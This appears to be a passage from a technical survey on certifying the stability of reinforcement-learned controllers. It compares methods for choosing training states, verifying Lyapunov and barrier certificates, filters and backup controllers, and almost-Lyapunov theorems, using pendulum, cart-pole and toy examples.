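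*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) uses a more flexible V that increases along every straight line out from the equilibrium. Any sublevel set that contains a state therefore also contains the straight line from that state to the equilibrium. This restriction does no harm in the plane example, where trajectories are straight. A pendulum's trajectories curve, so one that starts directly behind a pocket may go around it and converge, but a certified region based on this V would still have to exclude the starting state. The paper reports that some pendulum trajectories starting outside the certified region converged, but it doesn't attribute this to the restriction.

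Other methods also leave good states uncertified. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. V decreases over a region too large for any sublevel set inside the target domain to cover, and the paper concludes that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. This is plausible but not proved, because a trajectory can start where V decreases and move to where it increases.

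*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) reports that, in a method that searches for a polynomial V, picking a larger set on which to prove stability doesn't always lead to a larger certified region. The policy is the same whichever set the user picks, so its behavior isn't the cause.

### Measured regions of trained controllers

The region of a single reinforcement-learned controller may not cover the desired area. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Graphs*, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) addressed this by training many controllers with PPO, each with its own target state, and handing the system from one to the next. They tested the method on a system with two state variables, each between −5 and 5, and two controls limited to ±0.5. Each controller trained for a million steps on episodes that started near its target.

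They estimate each controller's region as a ball around its target. After training a neural V on sampled states near the target, they test 1,000 states in a thin ring around it and move outwards ring by ring until a state violates the Lyapunov conditions or the radius reaches a preset maximum. One sampled violation therefore ends the search in every direction, which is the simplest form of the cap on ρ.

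Each new controller's target must lie inside an existing controller's ball, so that the system can switch controllers when it arrives. To get from (−4, −4) to (4, 4), the program built a tree of 23 controllers and used 10 of them in the final path. Covering the whole square took 37 controllers. Their balls must average at least 2.7 square units each to cover the square's 100 square units, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.93. The program rejected controllers whose balls were too small, so these figures describe only the more successful ones.

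The balls are only estimates, because a ring where all 1,000 sampled states passed could still contain violations in up to about 0.3 percent of its area, at 95 percent confidence. A ball is also not generally a sublevel set of V, so a trajectory can leave the ball even if V decreases everywhere inside it. The experiment also doesn't show why the balls are so small. Possible reasons are that the policies were trained on nearby starts, that V was trained on nearby states, that a ball can't follow the shape of the true region, and that the preset maximum may have stopped some searches early.

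Xu and Tran measured much more irregular regions by simulation alone. They trained controllers for a cart and pole with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. Training episodes started with all four state variables within ±0.08 and ended if the cart moved more than 0.2 meters from the center or the pole leaned more than 0.2 radians. They then tested the controllers from starting states across the full ±0.2 range of positions and angles, with velocities up to ±10. The training starts fill about a hundred-thousandth of that test range, although training episodes also visited states outside the starting range.

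Each test run lasted 40 seconds. It counted as a success if the pole stayed within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second and the cart never went past its 0.2-meter limit. The table gives the results for 80,979 starts.

| Model used in training | Model used in the test | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Detailed | 57% |
| Simplified linear | Simplified linear | 33% |
| Simplified linear | Detailed | 20% |

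These percentages are not shares of the box's volume, because after a first round of 5,000 random starts, Xu and Tran placed further samples around the starts that had already succeeded, to find the outer edge of the region. Success also doesn't require the cart to settle at the center, so a successful start may lie outside the region of attraction.

The measurements show that training from a narrow range of starting states need not produce a narrow region. Almost none of the box lies in the starting range, yet the controller trained on the detailed model succeeded from tens of thousands of starts. Both controllers trained from the same range, but on the detailed model one succeeded almost three times as often as the other, so something other than the start distribution caused the difference. Many of the failures were probably unavoidable, because a cart moving at 10 meters per second crosses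 the entire permitted track in 0.04 seconds.

Results also differ between learning algorithms. Long and colleagues found that a PPO policy failed to stabilize a cart and pole from some starting states. They tested certificates for the other two policies on that task, and their relaxed decrease condition held at all one million sampled states.

*Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares controllers by how often V rises along simulated trajectories. V rose least often under the paper's own method, but the paper claims the largest region for that method only if "almost Lyapunov" conditions hold. These conditions can allow V to rise on small sets under further assumptions. Such assumptions are necessary because even a tiny set can hold a trajectory forever, as the trapping pocket shows.

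### Separating the losses

No published study appears to separate the volume lost to exploration gaps from the volume lost to a weak V or loose bounds. Li and colleagues came closest by varying how they chose training states for the cart and pole and the planar quadrotor. No run with random sampling passed even the check on simulated trajectories, while every run with their own sampling method passed both that check and the gradient search. But they trained the policy and V together on the same states, and they report success rates for this comparison, not volumes.

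A cleaner experiment would use one task, one verifier, and policies that share an architecture, learning algorithm and number of training steps and differ only in their start distribution. The pendulum is a good choice because it has only two state variables, so a program can compute its recoverable states on a grid. Four groups of policies, each with many random seeds, would train on episodes that start with angular velocities up to ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8 respectively. Reda and colleagues varied the starts of walking robots in this way but had no certificates to compare.

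All starting states should be recoverable. If the wider distributions included unrecoverable ones, the groups trained on them would waste more of their training, making the comparison unfair. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) applies a similar rule to make training more efficient, drawing starting states only from a set in which some control can keep the system.

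After training, the experimenters would freeze each policy, fit a new V to it by the same procedure, and run a verifier that works after training, such as the one that Yang and colleagues use. Three ratios then separate the losses:

| Ratio of volumes | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Region of attraction to recoverable states | bad actions by the policy |
| Largest sublevel set without a known violation to region of attraction | the shape of V |
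| Certified region to that sublevel set | loose bounds or a time limit |

The product of the three ratios is the certified share of the recoverable states. One could find the region of attraction by simulating from a fine grid of states, and the largest sublevel set without a known violation by running a long gradient search. For network C in the one-dimensional example, the ratios are 0.33, 0.997 and nearly 1, so almost all of the loss comes from the policy. For network A, they are 1, 0.99 and nearly 1.

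A low first ratio shows that the policy acts badly somewhere, but not necessarily in an exploration gap. To check, the experimenters could record which grid cells training visited, replace the policy's actions in the unvisited cells with those of a controller known to work there, and simulate again. The recoverable states that converge only after this replacement are the ones where the policy fails because of exploration gaps. Switching between two controllers can itself cause failures, so this count would probably be somewhat too low.

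If training from a wider range of starting states raised the first ratio and left the other two unchanged, the certified region would grow because the policy had improved. But this training might also produce a network with sharper bends, which are harder for a verifier to bound. The third ratio would then fall, and the certified region could shrink even though the policy recovered from more states.

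## Does training from more states close the gap?

Networks A, B and C ended up with different values of c because no training episode went beyond 1. Suppose episodes instead start uniformly in [−3, 3] and continue while x stays within [−5, 5]. The data then includes states above 1, so c affects the return, which is highest at network A's value, c = 0. If training finds this optimum, network C's region of attraction grows from ±4/3 to ±4, which covers every recoverable state.

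The example is easy because only one parameter needs correcting and a wide range of starting states reaches every state that matters. In larger systems, the result depends heavily on how the experimenters choose the extra states.

### Wider random starts

Rajeswaran and colleagues redesigned their walking and swimming tasks so that policies would have to cope with more of the state space. Besides starting some episodes with the walker on the ground, they randomized the direction that the swimmer and the ant faced. They then compared three training conditions:

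- narrow starts, with episodes ending after a fall
- narrow starts, with episodes continuing after a fall
- varied starts, with episodes continuing after a fall

In the test, all policies started from the same positions and velocities, and the experimenters measured how far each robot traveled after a disturbance. They pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees. Training had included no such disturbances, so any resistance to them had to come from the states the policy had visited. The third condition did better than the second, even though the second already gave the policy experience of lying on the ground, which suggests that varied starts were important for the best results.

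The experiment is weaker evidence about neural networks, because most of the paper's policies were either linear or built on random sine features, with only one trained layer. Distance traveled also doesn't show whether a system converges. In a side result relevant to certification, linear policies were competitive on most of the standard tasks. On the redesigned walker task, though, the linear policy could get up and move forward but learned a less efficient gait than the others. Acting well in more states took a more flexible policy, which may be harder to verify.

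### Growing the starts outwards from the goal

Training from a wide range of starting states can fail if too few episodes succeed. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated seven-joint arm to slide a ring down a peg and to turn a key in a lock. The arm received a reward only when it completed the task. When episodes started from feasible positions sampled uniformly within 40 cm of the goal, the trained policies succeeded in about 10 percent of ring trials and 2 percent of key trials. Nearly all of those successes began with the ring already on the peg or the key almost in its final position.

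A simpler task, in which a point moves through a maze, shows one way this can happen. Early in training, a batch of episodes with uniform starts may contain only a few successes, all starting on the same side of the goal. The update then makes the policy move the point in the direction that worked in those episodes from everywhere, including the other side of the goal.

Florensa and colleagues' method, called a reverse curriculum, starts next to the goal and works backwards:

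1. Put one goal state on a list of starts.
2. From states on the list, take up to 50 random actions at a time and collect the states that result.
3. Train the policy on episodes that start from 200 of these states and from 100 starts saved in earlier rounds, which protect against forgetting.
4. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and return to step 2.

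With this method, the arm learned both tasks from a wide range of distant starts. Keeping every start in step 4, whatever its success rate, slowed learning but still worked better than sampling starts uniformly.

The selection in step 4 also filters out unrecoverable states. In the one-dimensional system, the list would spread outwards from 0 until it passed ±4. Starts beyond ±4 never succeed, so the method would drop them. If episodes started uniformly in [−8, 8] instead, half of them would start in unrecoverable states.

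A reward that measures distance from the goal, like Pendulum's, gives some signal from every start, so uniform starts may work better there than with the arm. But such a reward can also mislead the learner. When Florensa and colleagues added a distance penalty, results on the ring task changed little and the key task became considerably harder. A pendulum with a weak motor presents a similar difficulty because it sometimes has to swing away from upright in order to get there.

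The method needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state, and random actions must be able to lead from the goal to every start and back. The experiments also provide limited evidence about stability. Episodes ended as soon as the arm reached the goal, so the policies never had to stay there. All starts also had zero velocity, and a pendulum policy trained from such starts could still lack experience of high speeds, as in the standard Pendulum task.

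### Restarting from the agent's own past

The agents in relay evaluation failed when they took over from other agents, so Lan and colleagues first tried training extra SAC agents and starting the main agent's training episodes from states in those agents' runs. With one extra agent, the main agent's failure rate in Humanoid when starting from other SAC agents' states rose from 38.0 to 55.7 percent, perhaps because it overfitted to that one agent's runs. The rate fell to 11.4 percent with eight extra agents and was 13.2 percent with sixteen.

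Training sixteen extra agents is expensive, so the paper proposes Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which uses only the main agent's own history:

1. Start some episodes in the usual way and let them run for up to 1,000 steps. Start the others from a stored state and run them for much less time, since most failures come soon after a takeover.
2. After each episode, add a state to the store if the 50 rewards that followed it were high compared with those of other recent states. This filters out most states from which the robot was already falling.
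3. To choose a stored state for a restart, draw several at random whose recorded rewards are still good by the agent's current standard. Use the one with the lowest Q(x, π(x)), the critic's estimate of the return from there.

The chosen state has high recorded rewards but a low estimated return, so an earlier version of the policy probably handled it better than the current one. The table gives percentage failure rates in Humanoid as the number of candidates in step 3 grows. Hardened PPO is the paper's SA-PPO.

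| Source of test states | Ordinary SAC | Restarts, 1 candidate | Restarts, 2 candidates | Restarts, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0 | 19.7 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| TD3 | 33.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 48.8 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Hardened PPO | 83.8 | 64.2 | 48.5 | 25.2 |

With one candidate there is no selection, and restarts alone roughly halve the failure rate on SAC states. On hardened PPO states, most of the improvement comes from choosing the candidate with the lowest Q. Performance in ordinary use did not drop. After the same three million steps, the average return was 5,899 with restarts and 5,650 without.

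Keeping all old experience in the replay buffer made little difference in Humanoid. Each stored step records what an earlier policy did in an old state. Restarting from that state shows what happens when the current policy acts there, and training can then correct the policy.

The other robots gained less. On SAC states, restarts with five candidates reduced the failure rate from 26.9 percent to 7.3 or 9.6 percent in Walker2d, and from 32.6 percent to 9.8 or 14.1 percent in Hopper; the paper gives two different figures for each robot. In Hopper, the critic's estimates hardly differ between states where the agent fails and states where it succeeds, so Q values provide little basis for selection.

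Each agent trained with restarts still runs in a single posture of its own, but it can now move into that posture from many others. The final policy may therefore visit only a narrow set of states even if it was trained on a wide one.

Even the best figure in the table would be far too high for a certificate. The method also can't restart from a posture that no version of the agent ever reached.

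### Exploring before each episode

A physical robot can't jump to a stored state, but it can move around before its task begins. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses such movement to vary the states from which training starts. In each episode, an exploration policy that ignores the task's reward first acts for a random number of steps. The main policy then takes over and trains only on the steps that follow.

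A later version of the work, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explains why the main policy is not trained on the exploratory steps. In a grid world with four rooms, adding a small fraction of random steps to the replay buffer slightly improved performance in new grids but made the value estimates less accurate. The estimate for a state depends on the estimate for the next one, and a random step often leads to a state where the data do not include the result of the action the policy would take. When the main policy takes over after exploration, it generates the missing data.

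The paper then compared Explore-Go with a method that keeps exploring throughout training. The second method covered a larger share of all state-action pairs, but it had worse value estimates and performed worse in new grids. The share of states visited is therefore an incomplete measure of how well training has covered a region.

Exploration can also improve a policy in states it can't reach during training. Weltevrede and colleagues show this with a cross-shaped grid. Each of four training tasks has its own background color and its own starting arm, so along the best paths the color alone predicts the correct move. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four tasks but failed on a new color. An agent that explored before each episode saw every color with every move, and it handled the new color well.

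A pendulum policy could learn the same kind of false link. If the pendulum always swings up along one path, each angle comes with one particular speed, and the policy may learn to act on the angle alone. Exploration would break the link by producing the same angle at other speeds. But according to the 2024 paper, even a policy that acts correctly in every reachable state can be "arbitrarily bad" in unreachable ones. The designer would still have to relax CartPole's termination rule for training to cover larger pole angles.

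### Training on violations

A certificate's own conditions offer another way to choose training states. In counterexample-guided training, the program looks for states that break the conditions and trains on those. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularizing the joint training of a policy and V in this way. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the usual loop:

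1. Adjust the policy and V to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions on a set of training states.
2. Search the region for new states where the conditions fail.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training set and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the search finds no more.

If an exact solver does the search, stopping amounts to a proof, but a verifier still has to check the result of a gradient search.

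In Network C, the loop changes a parameter, c, that ordinary training did not change. Suppose V = x², κ = 0.01 and the goal is to certify all states below 2. Between 1 and 2, the next state is 0.5x + c(x − 1), and it must be at most 0.995x. The first counterexample is 1.5, where c = 2 gives a next state of 1.75. Training on that state until it passes lowers c to 1.485. A new search finds a violation at 1.9, and fixing it lowers c to 1.045. As further counterexamples approach 2, c settles near 0.99 and the whole interval passes.

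The retrained policy earns the same return as network C on the original starts, but the certificate covers only the retrained policy. C still diverges when started from 1.5, and retraining cannot prove it stable there. Anyone who needs a guarantee for a policy already in use has to replace it with the retrained one.

Churn can cause new violations in states that passed earlier, including visited ones, so each round has to search the whole region again. The retrained policy's return also has to be measured again.

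Counterexamples help less if the policy is poor to begin with. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, counterexample-guided training alone failed in every run on both the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, even when judged only by simulated trajectories. New counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them.

One solution is a first training stage that produces a roughly working policy. It uses a function V, with values between 0 and 1, to approximate Zubov's function. Values near 1 mark the edge of the region of attraction or states outside it. At each update, a gradient search picks one batch of states where V is below a threshold close to 1 and another where V is as near 1 as possible. Training only on states outside the region could make the estimated region collapse towards the equilibrium, while training only on states inside would do nothing to expand it. Uniform sampling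 rarely provides enough of both. For the cart and pole, the final region filled less than 1 percent of the training box, so almost all random states would lie outside it.

The method also enlarges the box during training. It starts with a small box, periodically simulates trajectories from the current estimate of the region, and expands the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories pass through. Earlier methods fixed the box in advance, which limited the region they could find. The second stage is counterexample-guided training, with a penalty that keeps V from changing much near the equilibrium and at the edge of the box.

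The table compares average volumes for systems that a verifier could check.

| System | Largest region from earlier methods | Li and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 130.3 | 302.5 | 2.3 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | 6.0 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | 3.8 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 24.1 | 122.0 | 5.1 |
| Cart and pole | 0.93 | 306.1 | 330 |

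The last ratio is less dramatic than it looks, because it corresponds to a region 4.3 times as wide in every direction and the earlier figure comes from a method that succeeded in only one of five runs. The methods also differ in their boxes, losses and treatment of time, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better-chosen states. Still, all five regions grew, and random sampling failed on the cart and pole in the paper's own runs.

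### Fine-tuning a reinforcement-learned policy

Reinforcement learning can supply the working policy that counterexample-guided training needs. According to Li and colleagues, several earlier methods depended on carefully tuned starting controllers, some from classical linear control and some from reinforcement learning. When the starting controller comes from reinforcement learning, the policy that passes verification is a modified version of it.

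Recent work covers parts of this process. Long and colleagues, who build certificates starting from the policy's value function, report that formally verifying such policies is still computationally challenging. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses the related problem of repairing a learned controller to meet safety requirements. Safety here usually means avoiding forbidden states, which a system can do without ever converging.

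*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) compares two ways of finding counterexamples for fine-tuning a safety certificate: listing the regions where the conditions fail, and sampling states uniformly and keeping those that fail. On a pendulum task, listing took 1,563 iterations to reach a verified certificate and sampling took 1,934. The spread between runs was 111 iterations with listing and 506 with sampling, so listing made training somewhat faster and more predictable. The pendulum task has only two dimensions, which is the easiest case for random sampling, and the paper finds that listing has a greater advantage on more complex tasks.

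Chaudhury and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which counterexamples to use in each round, or how many. Their method avoids the choice by training on computed bounds, which cover whole sets of states at once. However, it trains a new policy without external reward instead of fine-tuning an existing one.

A low violation rate is a common milestone in this work. The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for systems whose dynamics vary with a changing parameter, ends once fewer than 1 percent of the states tested violate the conditions and the store of counterexamples has stopped growing. The second stage is meant to enlarge the region of attraction. In any such method, the certificate is accepted only if it passes verification.

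The most useful measurement would be the certified region of one reinforcement-learned policy before and after fine-tuning, with the same verifier and time limit. Nobody seems to have published this measurement.

### States that training cannot add

Sampled starting states become sparse quickly as the number of state variables grows. A million training steps in episodes of 200 steps give 5,000 starts. If we divide the range of each state variable into ten parts, a pendulum has 100 cells, with about 50 starts in each. A cart and pole has 10,000 cells, or one start for every two cells. A planar quadrotor has one start for every 200 cells, and a quadrotor with 12 state variables has one for every 200 million.

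Episodes visit cells other than those they start in, but even if all million steps landed in different cells, they would reach only one in a million of the 12-dimensional quadrotor's cells. A network can still act correctly in cells it never visited. Sampling near the edge of the current region uses samples more efficiently than starting episodes uniformly, though that edge also grows with dimension.

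No choice of training states can bring unrecoverable states into the region of attraction. Lan et al. and Florensa et al. both filter out starting states that lead to poor results, which is sensible for training. But the filters cannot distinguish unrecoverable states from those the current policy handles badly, so they may also discard states that a better policy could recover from.

A further limit applies to a pendulum that can turn all the way round, even if every state is recoverable. Bhat and Bernstein showed in 2000 that no continuous feedback policy can make a resting position of a freely rotating body attract every state. The reason is topological, so a stronger motor would not remove the limit.

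To see why, suppose that a continuous policy did bring the pendulum upright from every state. The states in which the pendulum is at rest, one for each angle, form a closed loop that goes once around the circle of angles. As these states evolve under the policy, the loop may stretch and bend, but it can't tear because the motion is continuous, so it still goes once around the circle. If every state converged to upright, the whole loop would eventually lie within a few degrees of upright, and a loop confined to so few degrees can't go around the circle. So there must be at least one angle from which the pendulum, released at rest, never settles upright.

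The result applies to ordinary neural network policies that receive the sine and cosine of the angle, because their output changes continuously around the circle. It need not hold for a policy that receives the angle as a plain number, but both ways of representing that number have drawbacks. If the angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees at the bottom, the torque can jump there too, and small measurement errors can make the motor switch back and forth. If the angle keeps increasing past 180 degrees, the policy treats upright after a full turn as a different state from upright at the start, so it may swing the pendulum through an unnecessary turn to get back to zero.

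The states that fail to converge can be as thin a set as a curve, such as the boundary between states where the pendulum swings up on the left and states where it swings up on the right. Random starts would almost never land on this curve, and it would not measurably lower the return. A region of attraction could therefore fill nearly all of the state space's volume. But a certificate for a continuous policy can never cover every angle with the pendulum at rest, so the user has to leave some of these states out of the region to be certified.

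## What can be guaranteed when coverage stays incomplete?

The safest response to an exploration gap is to leave it out of the certificate. Networks A, B and C behave differently only beyond 1, so with V = x² and ρ = 1 a verifier certifies every state between −1 and 1 for all three. This result doesn't depend on how a network extrapolates, because a trajectory that starts in an invariant set of visited states never leaves it. However, the certificate omits a quarter of the width that could be certified for network C and three quarters for network A.

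Users who need a larger region can accept a weaker guarantee, either by tolerating small violations of the decrease condition or by checking it only at sampled states.

### Staying where the data is

The visited set is rarely invariant. For example, CartPole training data includes states just before an episode ends, when the pole is at 11.9 degrees and falling fast. No action can keep the system within the visited set from those states. The certificate therefore requires a subset of the visited states that the system can stay in.

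Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, find such parts from the density P(x, u) of state-action pairs in the training data. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G with two properties:

- G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u) for every pair
- for every pair (x, u), some next action u' gives G(x', u') ≤ G(x, u)

If G starts at or below −log c, the second property means that some sequence of actions keeps it there. The first property then keeps the density at c or above for ever. The least restrictive choice is

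G(x₀, u₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t of −log P(xₜ, uₜ) ],

which records the lowest density that the system must pass through from now on, even with the best choice of actions.

The actions in the data matter as much as the states. Suppose two data sets from the earlier system, x' = 1.5x + u, both cover the states from −2 to 2. In one, the actions are random values between −0.5 and 0.5. In the other, they are −x plus noise of up to 0.5. A state-action pair is familiar if the data contains a similar pair.

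With the random actions, the best familiar action at x = 2 is −0.5, which leads to 2.5. Deleting the states that must leave the familiar set lowers the limit from 2 to 1.667. Repeating the deletion lowers it to 1.444, then 1.296, and eventually 1. This removes half of the visited states. With the second data set, the action −x halves the state, so the system can stay in the whole interval. Kang and colleagues show the same contrast in a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards without control. The same deletion procedure finds viability kernels, and G contains its result for every density level.

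Planning a fixed number of steps ahead does not give the same guarantee as constraining the planner with G. For any horizon H, Kang and colleagues construct a data distribution where a planner that keeps the density high for the next H steps still ends up in a state where every action has almost zero density. This happens even when the planner has the exact dynamics and density. A planner constrained by G stays at a density of at least 1/(2(H + 1)).

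These guarantees assume an accurate density model. In their error analysis, Kang and colleagues assume that the fitted log density is within a fixed distance of the true one at every state-action pair, even rare pairs with little data. Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With a discount factor γ below 1, the guaranteed log density at step t is γ⁻ᵗ log c, before accounting for other errors. For γ = 0.99, a guaranteed density that starts at c = 0.0067 falls to about one in a million after 100 steps. Setting γ to 1 avoids this but requires an additional assumption about the system.

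Staying near the data doesn't ensure convergence either. Kang and colleagues used G to constrain a planner for a simulated one-legged hopper. The hopper often fell when the threshold was loose, and it stood still and never reached its target when the threshold was strict. A threshold in between let it hop to the target. For a stability certificate, G can mark a region of familiar states, but V must still decrease there.

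### Overriding the policy

A filter lets the learned policy act until its action would take the system out of a chosen set. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, build one from a barrier function B, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. At each moment the filter applies the control closest to the policy's own that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −γ(B),

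where γ is here an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but not once it reaches zero. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, a computer can solve this small optimization problem about 1,000 times a second.

Castañeda and colleagues train B on recorded demonstrations without fitting a density to the states. B should be positive at the demonstrated states, satisfy the barrier condition under the demonstrated actions, and be negative just outside the data. Since there are no recordings of states just outside the data, they generate them by fitting a model of the demonstrators' actions, picking random actions that have a low probability under it, and simulating one step.

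The method assumes that every demonstration is safe, meaning that none contains a state from which the system is bound to fail. A reinforcement learning replay buffer violates this assumption because early episodes often end in failure. The method can also generate states that are already familiar. In the one-dimensional system, applying no control at 0.4 is unusual for a policy that has learned u = −x, but it leads to 0.6, a familiar state. Training would then both raise and lower B at 0.6.

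In two simulated tasks with camera images as input, the filter substantially reduced drift from the demonstrations and made the system safer. But training penalizes violations of the barrier conditions only at sampled states, so a proof would require a verifier to check B, just as it has to check V.

Even a perfect barrier function doesn't make the system converge. Suppose a filter keeps network C inside [−2, 2] by requiring 4 − x'² to be at least half of 4 − x². From 1.5, network C moves the state to 1.75, which the filter allows. Network C then outputs a control of −0.25, which would move the state to 2.375, so the filter changes the control to −0.75 and the state becomes 1.88. The next state is 1.94, and the state keeps approaching 2. If the filter enforces the decrease condition x'² ≤ 0.99x² instead, the system converges from every state up to 3.96, but the certificate applies only to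 network C with the filter.

Another option is to switch to a backup controller. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a safe backup controller can guarantee stability in model-free reinforcement learning, even during online training. The backup needs its own certificate, and the switching rules need careful design.

Suppose network A backs up network C and takes over whenever network C would move the state beyond 3.96, the limit of A's certified region. From 1.5, network C moves the state to 1.75, 2.375 and 3.94. Network A then takes over and brings it down to 1.60 in nine steps. Network C's next move would now stay within the limit, so network C resumes control and pushes the state out again. Network A always hands back control at a state above 1.57, and network C pushes the state outwards from anywhere above 4/3, so the system cycles forever.

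The cycle disappears if network A keeps control until the state is inside network C's certified region, below 1.329. One more step under network A moves the state from 1.60 to 0.80. Network C then takes over permanently, because its certified region is invariant.

With this rule, the combined controller converges from every state in the backup's certified region. A backup is therefore most useful when a conventional controller already has a large certified region but performs less well than the learned policy. A linear backup would add little for a pendulum with a weak motor.

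### Tolerating small violations

A verifier that runs out of time leaves some boxes undecided. Their total volume is an upper limit on the volume where V might not decrease. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) proves that, in continuous time, such a limit can be enough to show that trajectories get close to the equilibrium.

Let f(x) be the closed loop's velocity at x, and let V̇ be the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. The theorem concerns a band of states D where V lies between c₁ and c₂. The bad set contains the states in D where V̇ ≥ −aV for a chosen rate a > 0, so V falls too slowly there or rises. The assumptions are:

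- f and the gradient of V change at a limited rate from state to state.
- f is nowhere zero in D.
- V̇ is below a·c₁ throughout D.
- Each connected piece of the bad set has a volume of at most ε, which is below a threshold calculated from the system.

For n state variables, there are then positive constants g and h such that V stays below c₂ along every trajectory that starts in D with V below c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε. After a finite time, V stays at or below c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate, because V may rise temporarily and the trajectory may end up near the equilibrium without converging to it. The theorem limits the volume of each bad piece but not the number of pieces.

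The proof limits how long a trajectory can stay in a bad piece. V̇ can't change abruptly, so if V rises at one state, the bad piece contains a small ball around that state. A cross-section of this ball, carried along the trajectory, sweeps out a tube inside the piece. The tube's volume is its cross-section times its length and can't exceed ε, so its length is limited. The trajectory also has a minimum speed, because f is never zero in D, so it must leave soon. V is falling when the trajectory enters the piece and when it leaves, and the time between is too short for V to rise overall. V can finish higher only if the trajectory starts or ends inside a bad piece, and the term gε allows for this.

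In the plane example, a state that enters the trapping pocket stops, however small the pocket is, which is why the minimum speed matters. The assumptions also limit how sharply a trajectory can turn, so it cannot circle inside a tiny piece.

In the paper's example, the theorem tolerates only a very small violation. A point spirals towards the origin, V is the squared distance, and V normally falls at a rate of 2V. Inside a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0), the inward motion weakens, and at the center V rises at one percent of its normal rate of fall. The disc's area of 3.14 × 10⁻⁴ is below the threshold of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴, so the theorem guarantees that trajectories starting slightly less than 1 from the origin come within 0.7044 of it. The disc fills 0.02 percent of the band between distances 0.7 and 1 from the origin, and Liu and colleagues call the threshold rather conservative.

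Making the disc smaller would hardly help. If V still rises at the same rate at the center, f has to change more steeply across the disc, and in two dimensions the threshold is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that steepness. Halving the radius therefore cuts both the disc's area and the threshold to a quarter. The threshold also falls rapidly with dimension, and would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ with six state variables and the same constants.

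Liu and colleagues also prove full convergence by applying the argument to a series of bands closer and closer to the equilibrium, which requires the permitted volume to shrink to zero as the bands approach it. Neither result carries over directly to discrete time, where a trajectory has no continuous path to sweep out a tube and can jump into a tiny pocket.

Chang and Gao brought almost-Lyapunov functions into reinforcement learning in 2021 with POLYC. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* describes how POLYC trains V as a separate network on data from the current policy. The training penalizes V where it is negative, where it rises from one recorded state to the next, and where it differs from zero at the goal. The same paper presents a similar method, LPPO, which also uses V to guide the policy. If V doesn't fall fast enough after an action, LPPO lowers that action's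 estimated advantage, so the policy learns to avoid it.

These penalties apply only at recorded states, so they provide no direct information about exploration gaps. The theorem requires a bound on the volume of bad states throughout the band, which the off-policy paper did not check for its pendulum. The theorem allows any number of bad pieces in the band if each is small enough, and the band excludes the states nearest the equilibrium. The paper incorrectly summarizes this as allowing a small number of violations near the equilibrium.

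### A sampled certificate for frozen policies

Long and colleagues keep the trained policy as it is and build V from its value function J:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01·|x|²

Here φ is a neural network that corrects J, and the last term makes V positive away from the goal. A second network outputs weights σ₁(x), …, σ_M(x) that average 1. If xᵢ is the state i steps after x, the relaxed decrease condition is

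(1/M) · Σᵢ σᵢ(x)V(xᵢ) ≤ 0.98·V(x).

The average covers M = 15 steps for the pendulum and 20 for the cart-pole. During training, the program simulates the frozen policy for M steps from sampled states and adjusts φ and the weights wherever the condition fails.

Because the weights average 1, at least one of the next M values must be at or below 0.98·V(x). The same argument applies from that state, so V falls by at least 2 percent within every M steps. This is a weak bound on speed. For the pendulum, the condition allows up to 3,420 steps before V first falls to 1 percent of its starting value, while a training episode lasts 200 steps.

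In the linear example x' = 2x + u, averaging over several steps makes it possible to certify stability at lower discount factors. The optimal policy is stable for discount factors above 1/3, but adding a quadratic term to the value function gives a one-step certificate only above 0.809. At 0.7, for instance, the policy is stable but this type of one-step certificate fails. Averaging over two steps lowers the limit to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to 1/3.

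If the weights are the same at every state, the relaxed condition is equivalent to an ordinary one-step condition on a different function. Long and colleagues used weights of 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2 when they trained a pendulum policy and V together. With these weights, W(x) = V(x) + 0.9·V(x₁) + 0.4·V(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the next two states, falls at each step exactly when the weighted average of the next three values of V is below V(x). The sublevel sets of V may no longer be invariant, so a trajectory can leave one temporarily and may pass through unvisited states.

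In the sampled checks of frozen policies, all 10,000 states passed for the pendulum policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC (a method that plans with a learned model), as did all one million states for the cart-and-pole policies trained with SAC and TD-MPC.

The excluded ball around the goal had a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole. The larger ball includes states where the cart is stationary half a meter from the center, or where the pole is stationary and leaning by almost 29 degrees. The results therefore support the claim that these policies swing the pole up near the goal, but do not show that they balance it there.

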